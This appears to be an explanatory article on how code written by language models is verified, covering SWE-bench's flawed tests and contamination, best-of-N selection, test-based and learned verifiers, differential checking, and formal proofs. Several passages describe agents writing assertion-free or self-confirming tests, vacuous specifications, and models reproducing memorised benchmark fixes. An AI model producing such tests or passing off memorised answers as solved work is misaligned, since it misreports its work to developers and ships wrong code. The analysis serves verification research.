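# Search and debate methods for verifying code written by language models

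## What does it take to verify code that a language model wrote?

Code verification means deciding whether a program does what it should. Mathematical proof is possible but uncommon for ordinary software, so most checking relies on weaker evidence from running the code, reading it, or both. Large language models, which generate text and code, have made code much easier to write than to check. A model can produce many versions of the same fix at once. Each version is a *candidate*, a finished program or set of edits that may or may not be correct. A *verifier* accepts, rejects or ranks the candidates. It can be a suite of tests, a model trained to score code, or another model instructed to look for faults.

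### One bug, from report to fix

Sympy is a Python library for algebra. One of its functions, `kernS`, turns text such as "(2*x)/(x-1)" into an expression the library can manipulate. A user reported that the function crashed on that input because one line tried to read the variable `kern` before it had a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the report as an example of a good, clear task.

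The report serves as the *specification*, the statement of what the code should do, but it shows only one failing input, so the reader has to infer that the function should work on every expression of that sort. A *patch* is a set of edits to an existing codebase, meant to resolve a reported issue. Here, a few lines that give `kern` a value, or avoid reading it, would probably be enough. A *test* is a small piece of code that runs the program and compares the result with the right answer. Sympy's developers added a test with their own fix. It asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals 2*x/(x-1), and it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

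Patches now often come from an *agent*, a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024), the agent's actions include searching the codebase, planning and editing, and it may run any test already in the project or write new ones. To fix the `kernS` bug, such an agent might find the function, write a short script that triggers the crash, edit the file, run the script again, run sympy's existing tests and submit the patch. The script is a *reproduction test*, which fails on the buggy code and should pass after the fix. The existing tests act as *regression tests*, which show whether the edit broke something that used to work. The full record of actions and observations in one attempt is a *trajectory*. Models usually sample their output with some randomness, so two attempts at the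 same bug can produce quite different trajectories and patches.

### How benchmarks decide that code is correct

The `kernS` bug is a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix. Its patch is then graded by *hidden tests*, which the model is not meant to see. Some of these tests, like the one-line test above, fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Others pass on both versions and catch patches that break existing behavior. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

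SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task that at least one of the three flagged as too vague or unfairly tested. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The annotators estimated that 196 would take a developer who knows what to do under fifteen minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. The software developer Simon Willison counted that 231 of the 500 come from the web framework Django and 75 from sympy, so a score on this benchmark largely measures short repairs to two well-known projects.

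Competitive-programming benchmarks instead give the model a self-contained puzzle, with the input format, the limits and usually a few sample inputs and outputs, and the model writes a whole program from scratch. A judging system runs the program on inputs the model has not seen, compares the output with the right answer, and enforces limits on time and memory. The task is specified far more tightly than in a GitHub issue, and there is no surrounding codebase to break. Here too, code counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests, although a test suite can pass wrong code and fail correct code.

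Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen sharply since 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks with the best open-source agent software of the time. On September 1, 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, each with a command line as its only tool. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so little is left to measure. Success rates of 20% to 40% in experiments from 2024 and 2025 therefore belong to much weaker models, and a method that added ten points then could not add as much to today's best models on these tasks.

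The 97% may overstate what models can do. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and benchmark material in the models' training data as the reasons. The projects are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Reviewers in OpenAI's audit judged about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, yet a model that scores 97% fails only 15. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements, but memory of the original fixes probably explains much of the difference.

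The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has longer tasks, but top scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation.

### Having a correct candidate and picking it

*Pass@1* is the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt. *Pass@N* is the share for which at least one of N attempts is correct. Pass@N is always at least as high as pass@1 and often much higher, but on its own it is not much use in practice, because it assumes an oracle that can identify a correct attempt. *Best-of-N* is the practical version, in which the model produces N candidates, a verifier ranks them, and the top one is submitted. The *selection gap* is the difference between pass@N and the share of tasks that best-of-N solves.

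If a model solves every task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Picking one of the ten at random gives a correct solution only 30% of the time. How much of that 67-point gap can be closed depends on how well the verifier identifies correct attempts.

In practice the gain is smaller, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose instead that the model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. Pass@1 is still 30%, but pass@10 is now only about 50%, and no verifier choosing among the ten samples can exceed that. So a good verifier helps most on tasks the model sometimes solves, and doesn't help on tasks where it always fails or always succeeds.

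*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) attributes a model's inconsistent success on a fixed task to the number of decisions it must make in a row. If each decision is right 80% of the time, and one wrong decision makes the attempt fail, then the probability of getting T decisions right is 0.8^T. For ten decisions, that is about 11%. It rises to 60% if each decision is right 95% of the time, and to 90% at 99%, so modest gains in reliability per step produce large gains over a whole task.

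The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can notice its mistakes. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the agent catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 90% per step, and it completes ten steps with no unrepaired mistakes in 35% of attempts. But performance is still uneven. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the 500 tasks over 64 runs, though some of those tasks were defective.

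If a team merges ten patches without checking them, and each patch has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 74%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can approve wrong code, which is a *false acceptance*, or refuse correct code, which is a *false rejection*. Consider a made-up verifier that looks at 100 candidates, 40 of them correct:

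| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 36 | 4 (false rejections) | 40 |
| Wrong code | 18 (false acceptances) | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 36 out of 54, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, 36 out of 40, or 90%. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.77. It drops sharply if either precision or recall is low.

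F1 measures performance on only one class, here "correct". If 90 of 100 candidates are correct, a verifier that approves all of them without reading any has 90% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.95. *Macro-F1* fixes this by computing F1 separately for "correct" and for "wrong" and averaging the two. The verifier that approves everything never identifies wrong code, so its F1 is zero for "wrong" and its macro-F1 is 0.47. The verifier in the table gets 0.77 and 0.79, for a macro-F1 of 0.78. The meaning of a reported figure also depends on which class a study measures. Studies of bug-finding often treat "has a bug" as the class of interest, and there recall means the share of bugs that the reviewer caught.

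Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. The verifier in the table accepts 90% of correct code and 30% of wrong code. If it kept those rates on harder tasks, where only 10 candidates in 100 are correct, it would accept 9 correct candidates and 27 wrong ones, and its precision would fall from 67% to 25%. This is a good reason to distrust a precision figure reported without the share of correct candidates.

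Which error matters more depends on the use. A false rejection matters little if the pool holds another correct candidate, but it matters a great deal if the rejected candidate was the only correct one. A false acceptance puts a bug into the product.

### Checking against producing

This kind of verification works only if a model can judge code better than it can write it. Often it can, and the difference is called the *generator-verifier gap*. The gap may exist because running code reveals facts that its author didn't have while writing it. For example, anybody can run `kernS` on twenty expressions and watch for crashes without knowing where in the file `kern` should get its value.

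Rejecting a candidate is easier than accepting it, because one failing input is enough to reject it, while accepting it requires confidence that it works on every untested input. A model that misread the issue when it wrote the patch may well misread it the same way when it checks the patch.

Zainullina and colleagues report a result consistent with the idea that checking code is easier than writing it. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent running on GPT-4o solved 22% (11 tasks) with single attempts. When a separate model picked one of five attempts, the rate rose to 34% (17 tasks). The picker started from Llama 3.1 70B, which they describe as relatively modest next to GPT-4o, and it had never trained on GPT-4o's trajectories. The result is encouraging, but the 34% has no error estimate. The picker had also trained on about 80,000 trajectories from other models, labeled with their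 outcomes, so some of its skill came from that training, and the result does not isolate how much easier checking is than writing. Even a large difference in difficulty does not guarantee that every method of exploiting it will work. In later experiments, the size of the difference did not predict when debate helps.

### Review as the bottleneck

The best recent evidence on what happens when code is produced faster than people can review it comes from a single company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The firm reached that goal in ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI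 authorship.

Total volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. As a result, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer covered rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

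The study detected no drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have worked well enough, or there may be bugs that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and are weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain. The firm also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so the pressure on code review may be milder elsewhere. But automated reviewers at this company already check more of the code than people do, so their accuracy matters in practice.

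### Tests, search and argument

There are three broad ways to verify code that a language model wrote. One is to run the code on tests and check its behavior. Tests take few resources to run, and a persuasive argument is unlikely to change their results, but someone has to write them, and they cover only the cases their author thought of.

A system that uses search checks code while writing it. It explores different sequences of edits and uses *value estimates* to decide which to continue. These are predictions of how likely unfinished work is to end in a correct solution. If they are accurate enough, the system can put less effort into attempts that would fail.

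Methods based on argument rely on reasoning about the code. One model, the *proposer*, offers a solution. Another, the *critic*, looks for faults in the solution or in a review of it. A *judge*, either a model or a person, then decides. The natural comparison is *single-pass review*, which takes a fraction of the work because one reviewer reads the code once and gives a verdict.

A single system can combine these families of methods. In SWE-Search, the agent runs tests as it works, a tree search uses value estimates to choose which sequence of edits to extend, and models debate to choose which finished patch to submit.

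## How much does a passing test prove?

A passing test makes it more likely that a candidate is correct, but how much more depends on how often wrong code passes the same test. Suppose a model generates a test that, like the made-up verifier above, accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. If 40% of candidates are correct, one pass raises a candidate's probability of being correct from 40% to 67%.

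The figure comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of correct code ÷ pass rate of wrong code)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. The odds of correct to wrong start at 2 to 3, and one pass makes them 2 to 1. A pass on a second, independent test with the same rates makes them 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. A failure on this test is stronger evidence than a pass, because it multiplies the starting odds by 10 ÷ 70, or one seventh, which lowers the probability from 40% to about 9%.

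The 86% figure assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that wrong candidates that passed the first test are no more likely than other wrong candidates to pass the second. If the second test misses exactly the same errors, every candidate that passed the first also passes the second, and the probability stays at 67%. Most real pairs of tests probably fall between these extremes. If wrong code that passed the first test passes the second 65% of the time, instead of 30%, the probability reaches only 73%. Twenty passing tests that all try the same sort of input may provide little more evidence than one.

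### Retrying until something passes

Candidates take little effort to produce, so an obvious strategy is to generate them until one passes and submit that one. As in the earlier example, if only 10% of candidates are correct, a test with the same pass rates has a precision of 25%. The first candidate to pass is effectively a random pick from all those that would pass, so it is correct 25% of the time. Getting a pass takes about three attempts on average, and allowing a thousand would not change the 25%.

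In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use this argument against the enthusiasm for repeated sampling, which rests partly on a finding that pass@N rises predictably with the number of samples over several orders of magnitude. But pass@N assumes a perfect verifier, or oracle. The verifiers available for code are mostly unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and model judges, which sometimes accept wrong solutions. More sampling doesn't correct these errors, so the quality of the verifier limits accuracy.

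Things get worse when some tasks are beyond the model altogether. Take the earlier example of a model that solves half its tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, and give it the same 90%/30% test. Per 100 tasks, the expected results are:

| | Correct patch submitted | Wrong patch submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, submitted only if it passes | 27 | 21 | 52 |
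| Retry until an attempt passes | 41 | 59 | 0 |

Retrying solves 14 more tasks and submits 38 more wrong patches. On the impossible tasks, every patch that eventually passes is wrong. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. In the simpler example, where an accepted candidate is correct 25% of the time, submitting it does more harm than good on average if the harm from a wrong patch is more than a third of the benefit from a correct one.

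The main objection is that the argument assumes a fixed test and a rule of taking the first candidate that passes. A developer with a hundred candidates can also compare them with one another, as many ranking methods do, or use some of the computation to build better tests. If the likelihood ratio were 20 instead of 3, an accepted candidate would be correct 69% of the time even if only one candidate in ten were correct. Extra computation can therefore still help a lot despite the limit, as long as a good part of it goes into checking. Capping the number of attempts also helps, because a long run of failures suggests that the model can't do the task.

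### Who wrote the test

Regression tests predate the patch, so they are unlikely to share its mistakes. A patch that breaks one is probably wrong, unless the issue asks for a change in the behavior that the test checks. But passing them is weak evidence that the patch fixes the issue, because a patch that edits nothing also passes all of them.

A reproduction test targets the bug, so wrong patches should fail it more often. How much more often depends on who wrote the test. Sympy's developers knew what `kernS` should return when they wrote their test for it, but they tested only one input. A function that returned 2*x/(x-1) for every input would pass.

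A passing test is usually the weakest evidence when the model that wrote the patch also wrote the test, because the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both. Suppose an agent reads the `kernS` report as a request to stop the crash. It might give `kern` an arbitrary value, which makes the function return the wrong expression, and then write a test that checks only that the call finishes. The test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code even though the patch is wrong. An agent can also run its patch and copy the output into the test as the right answer. Having a different model write the test from the issue alone should make shared mistakes less likely, though two models can misread an ambiguous issue in the same way.

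In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent gains from checking its own work. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In one experiment, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. The prompt told it to assume the patch was wrong, to act as a hostile reviewer, and never to take the expected answer from the current code's output. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With audits, the agent resolved 184 tasks and used more than four times as many steps as single attempts without audits, which resolved 189.

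The tests help explain this. Before further training, the model's median test was 42 lines long and contained no assertions, which compare a result with the right answer. A test without assertions can fail only if the code crashes.

### Running the same test with and without the patch

*Differential checking* catches some of these empty tests and takes little compute. It runs the agent's reproduction test with and without the patch. If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch has changed the behavior that the test measures. If the test passes both times, it never exercised the bug, and the candidate gets no credit for passing.

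Mohsin and colleagues built a search around this check. It tries up to eight combinations of a place in the codebase to edit and an approach to the repair, and scores each patch as follows:

- 1.2 if the test fails on the reverted code and passes on the patched code, the project's existing tests still pass, and the reproduction test runs the lines that the patch changed.
- 1.0 if the two runs differ in the right way but one of those additional checks is missing.
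- 0.3 if the test passes on the patched code and the run on the reverted code gives no verdict.
- 0 if the test passes on both versions, or if there is no usable result.

The search ends when a score reaches 1.0. If a test passes on both versions, the search drops that location. The search has no access to the hidden tests.

A patch that fails a regression test can still score 1.0 and end the search, because the scoring makes the questionable assumption that the test was already failing before the patch. Running the regression tests on the reverted code too would show whether it was.

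| Procedure | Tasks resolved (of 500) | Agent steps per resolved task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 219 |
| Self-audit | 184 (36.8%) | 1,029 |
| Eight samples | 234 (46.8%) | 1,179 |
| Search with differential checking | 264 (52.8%) | 503 |
| The same search without the reverted run | 237 (47.4%) | 665 |

The search resolved six points more than the eight-sample baseline with 48.1% of its steps. Without the run on the reverted code, nearly all of that gain disappeared. Part of the loss occurred because the search can't drop locations without that run, and losing that ability alone lowered the share of tasks resolved by 1.6 points. Early stopping didn't change the number of tasks resolved, but it saved many steps. Without it, each resolved task took 728 steps. Removing the regression and coverage checks reduced the number of resolved tasks by only three.

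The six-point gain is probably real, but on 500 tasks it is only about two standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples. Mohsin and colleagues also developed the method on these tasks. The number of steps is an imperfect measure of computation, because it leaves out the length of the model's outputs and the time spent running tests.

Differential checking does not catch a misreading shared by the test and the patch. The imagined `kernS` test checks only that the call finishes. It fails on the reverted code and passes on the patched code, so the wrong patch could get the full score of 1.2.

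### Training a model to write tests that catch errors

Mohsin and colleagues also trained the model to write better tests. They trained on 230 of the 500 tasks and kept the other 270 for evaluation. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 5,061 examples from earlier attempts, with more weight on correct patches, short attempts, and attempts that explored new parts of the code. This raised pass@1 on the 270 tasks from 31.9% to 35.2%.

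The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For each task, the model wrote a patch and a test. The training software then altered the patch to introduce bugs, for example by shifting a boundary or changing the logic, and counted how many of these variants the test caught. A variant counted as caught only if an assertion failed, so a test that crashed earned nothing. The software also removed any variant that passed the benchmark's own tests, because it might be correct. Rejecting a correct patch lowered the reward, and accepting a wrong one lowered it more. Writing a correct patch still earned more than everything else combined.

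Pass@1 rose to 43.0%, compared with 39.6% for training that rewarded only correct patches, so the reward for good tests seems to have improved the patches as well. The median test now had 11 assertions in 33 lines. Mohsin and colleagues also tried using the original model to write patches and replacing only its verifier with the trained one, which raised the share of tasks resolved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

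They then had the different versions of the model write tests for one fixed set of correct and wrong patches:

| | Original model | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted | 68% | 80% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 30% | 12.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.3 | 6.3 |

If 40% of candidates are correct, a pass on the trained model's test raises the probability that a candidate is correct to 81%. But Mohsin and colleagues report that only 41.7% of the patches that pass the trained model's tests are correct, up from 23.5% for the original model. Bayes' rule gives a figure close to 41.7% when one candidate in ten is correct.

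The tests were also better at catching the kinds of errors the model had trained on. They rejected 91% of broken variants of familiar types but only 74% of wrong patches that other systems had written in real attempts at a fix. In the comparison using real attempts, they accepted 78% of correct patches, so the likelihood ratio was 78 ÷ 26, or 3, the same as for the made-up test at the start of this section. The 74% is still 12 points higher than before reinforcement learning, and it is the more realistic figure for unfamiliar kinds of patches.

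On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 15.7% to 20.2%, but raised the precision of the tests only from 21.0% to 24.7%. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, the model resolved none of 113 tasks before or after training. Today's best models are far stronger and presumably write better tests, but these experiments don't measure how much better.

### Errors in the benchmark's own tests

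In all these experiments, "correct" means that a patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which make errors of their own.

Many of the known errors are false rejections. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix need not have. One task is to make the Python code checker pylint read type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the issue. A sympy task describes one bug in the function `nthroot_mod`, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

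In its later post on coding benchmarks, OpenAI attributes such problems to the origin of the tests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, and have no reason to allow for every other solution.

False acceptances are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to recheck a patch that passed. Two projects looked for them by generating more tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool that writes tests on which a model's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. This is similar to differential checking, but it compares the patch with the developers' fix instead of the reverted code. A difference is not always an error, since the issue may not specify some behavior, but it shows a reviewer where to look. The study also found that SWE-bench's grading skips test files that the developers' fix did not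 modify. A patch can therefore break something those files check and still count as a success, which the study concludes inflates scores significantly.

*UTBoost* (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench and compared how the developers' fix and the passing patches behaved on them. The method only works on tasks with at least one passing patch, which made up 74.6% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 81.6% of SWE-bench Verified. It therefore can't examine the tasks that no agent had solved, some of which may be unsolved because the original tests rejected correct patches.

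A stricter standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. The research organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

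The figure of one half is relative to a human baseline. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. After the adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

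Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of passing patches are broken. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. Fussiness over details doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because METR found much the same gap when it counted as acceptable every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

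METR also looked for false rejections and found them in only 1 of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be common. The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found are 16% of the whole benchmark, and a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a rate like that.

### What a proof adds

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *formal verification*, a person or a model writes a precise property of the program and proves that it holds for every input within a stated range. Software then checks each step of the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such effort with a language model. Working with Theorem, a partner company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

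*Fuzz tests* are small programs that feed a library enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a system that turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail, in proofs totaling about 180 million lines. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Fuzzing could not have given the same assurance, because it can never try all the inputs.

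According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It proves only that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This doesn't establish that the libraries are correct, since a version of `kernS` that always returned 7 would satisfy such a property.

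Errors like this, where the program runs normally but does the wrong thing, are called *logic bugs*. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proving that a program has no logic bugs requires a specification of its correct behavior. Occasionally a published standard provides one. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. Most software has no such standard. A full specification of `kernS` would have to define the right expression for every string, and writing that might be harder than writing the function.

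Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, specification and modeling become the bottleneck. A language model can write the specification too, but it can misread the task when it does, just as it can when writing a test. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Verified but Vacuous*, where the task is to return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the proof checker.

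Researchers rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal statement of what their output should be, so the checker had established only more basic facts about them, such as that they finish running. Only 1.9% included formal statements linked to a separately defined specification.

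Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires that link, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed the hidden tests. Some of those tests may be faulty, but a specification that leaves out part of the task would also cause such failures.

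## How do tests and learned verifiers choose among finished candidates?

Few tasks come with a full specification, so a selector usually has to rely on incomplete tests and evidence from the candidates themselves. Comparing candidates can reveal more than examining one alone. If two programs give different outputs on the same input, and the task allows only one correct output, at least one program is wrong.

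### Grouping programs by behavior

DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, generated huge numbers of programs for each problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) limited it to ten submissions per problem, to imitate the penalties of a real contest. AlphaCode first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands. A separately trained model then wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

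Grouping doesn't require knowing the right outputs. It probably works because correct programs tend to behave alike and so form larger groups than incorrect ones, which can fail in many ways. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of over 5,000 contest participants, according to *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022), a paper on teaching programming.

### Counting tests as well as programs

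Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the model write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they all pass

Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. A model writes five programs. Two of them apply the full rule, and the other three check only whether the year is divisible by 4. The model also writes four tests:

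| | 2023: no | 2024: yes | 1900: no | 2100: no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule (2 programs) | pass | pass | pass | pass | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Divisible by 4 (3 programs) | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The programs in the largest group are wrong, and AlphaCode's method would submit one of them first. CodeT picks a correct program. AlphaCode's second submission would also be correct, but a developer who wants a single patch would receive only the first.

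If the test for 2100 is replaced with a test that 2000 is a leap year, all four tests are still correct, but the three wrong programs now pass three of them and score 9, so CodeT picks a wrong program. An incorrect test can have the same effect. If the model had given "yes" as the expected answer for 1900 in the original table, the wrong programs would win by 9 to 6. Chen and colleagues call a test *toxic* if some wrong program passes it and the reference solution fails it.

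CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. The second assumption fails when several programs misread the task in the same way. One task was to sort a list in a direction that depends on the sum of its first and last values, but four programs summed the whole list instead. They passed 138 tests and scored 552 (4 × 138), higher than three correct programs that passed 158 tests and scored 474 (3 × 158).

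Choosing only by the number of tests passed would also cause errors. On another task, 30 wrong programs passed 226 tests and 61 correct ones passed 218. CodeT chose correctly because it also counted how many programs passed.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and 100 programs per task, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval exercises solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. A replication of AlphaCode's grouping method reached 55.1%, and picking a correct program whenever one existed would have reached 92.1%. On CodeContests, whose contest problems are much harder, CodeT raised the share solved from 0.7% to 2.1%, although the model had written at least one correct program for 13.9% of the problems. Weaker models did better when code-davinci-002 wrote their tests. One model's HumanEval score rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, so its own tests had failed to identify correct programs it had already written.

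The scoring rule is still in use in *SPARK* (2026), which breaks ties with measures of code quality. Breaking ties this way may favor code that is easier to maintain, but code quality is weak evidence about which of two tied programs is correct.

### Finding an input that separates two programs

In the leap-year example, the two rules disagree on only three years in every 400. A test on a randomly chosen year would almost never tell the programs apart, so it makes sense to look for those years directly.

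Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation*, built a system that does this. S\* generates 16 programs and gives the model up to two rounds to repair each one, using the results of the public example tests. It then selects a program as follows:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and S\* groups the programs by their outputs, much as AlphaCode did.
2. For each pair of groups, S\* takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs on which the two should differ.
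3. S\* runs both programs on those inputs and shows the model the outputs. The model picks the better program, whose group gets a point.
4. S\* submits a random program from the group with the most points.

For the leap-year programs, the model might propose 1900 as an input, get one "yes" and one "no", and choose the output it judges correct. This avoids predicting outputs in advance, a common source of bad tests, and gives the wrong group no advantage for having three members. But the model still has to apply the leap-year rule correctly. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, and ten groups require 45.

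S\* raised GPT-4o mini's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, from 40.9% to 61.3%. Much of this gain came from the repairs. A separate experiment compared selection methods on four models with eight candidates each:

| Selection after the public tests | Average solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice among programs that pass | 53.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 55.3% |
| A model compares the programs | 55.7% |
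| S\*'s separating inputs | 57.5% |

These averages come from the results that Li and colleagues list for each model. They report an average of 53.1% for generated tests and conclude that such tests don't help, but their four results average 55.3%. Separating inputs beat a model's judgment by less than two points, and Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but separating inputs came first on all four models.

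*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes SkyCoder, a variant that uses no public tests. SkyCoder gives both programs in a pair a point whenever their outputs match, which amounts to a majority vote. In the leap-year example, it would favor the three wrong programs.

*CodeMonkeys* (2025), which repairs real codebases, treated producing a correct candidate and picking it as separate problems. It sampled many pairs of an edit and a test for each SWE-bench issue, and at least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of issues (pass@N). According to Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *LatentSift*, CodeMonkeys then runs more computation to choose among the candidates, using generated tests and a model that selects an edit.

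### Running tests or reading the trajectory

An *execution-based* verifier runs tests on each candidate. An *execution-free* verifier is a model that reads the candidate, often along with its trajectory, and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. Zainullina and colleagues used an execution-free verifier to pick among GPT-4o's patches. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of verifier on the same patches. Its agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified.

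The execution-based verifier used a second agent, trained to write scripts of about ten tests for each issue. This agent could look at the project's existing tests and run its own. The verifier first kept the patches that passed the most regression tests, then ranked those by how many generated tests they passed. The execution-free verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model trained on successful and failed trajectories to answer whether an attempt had succeeded. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

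| Method | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Trajectory scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 attempts | 64.4% |

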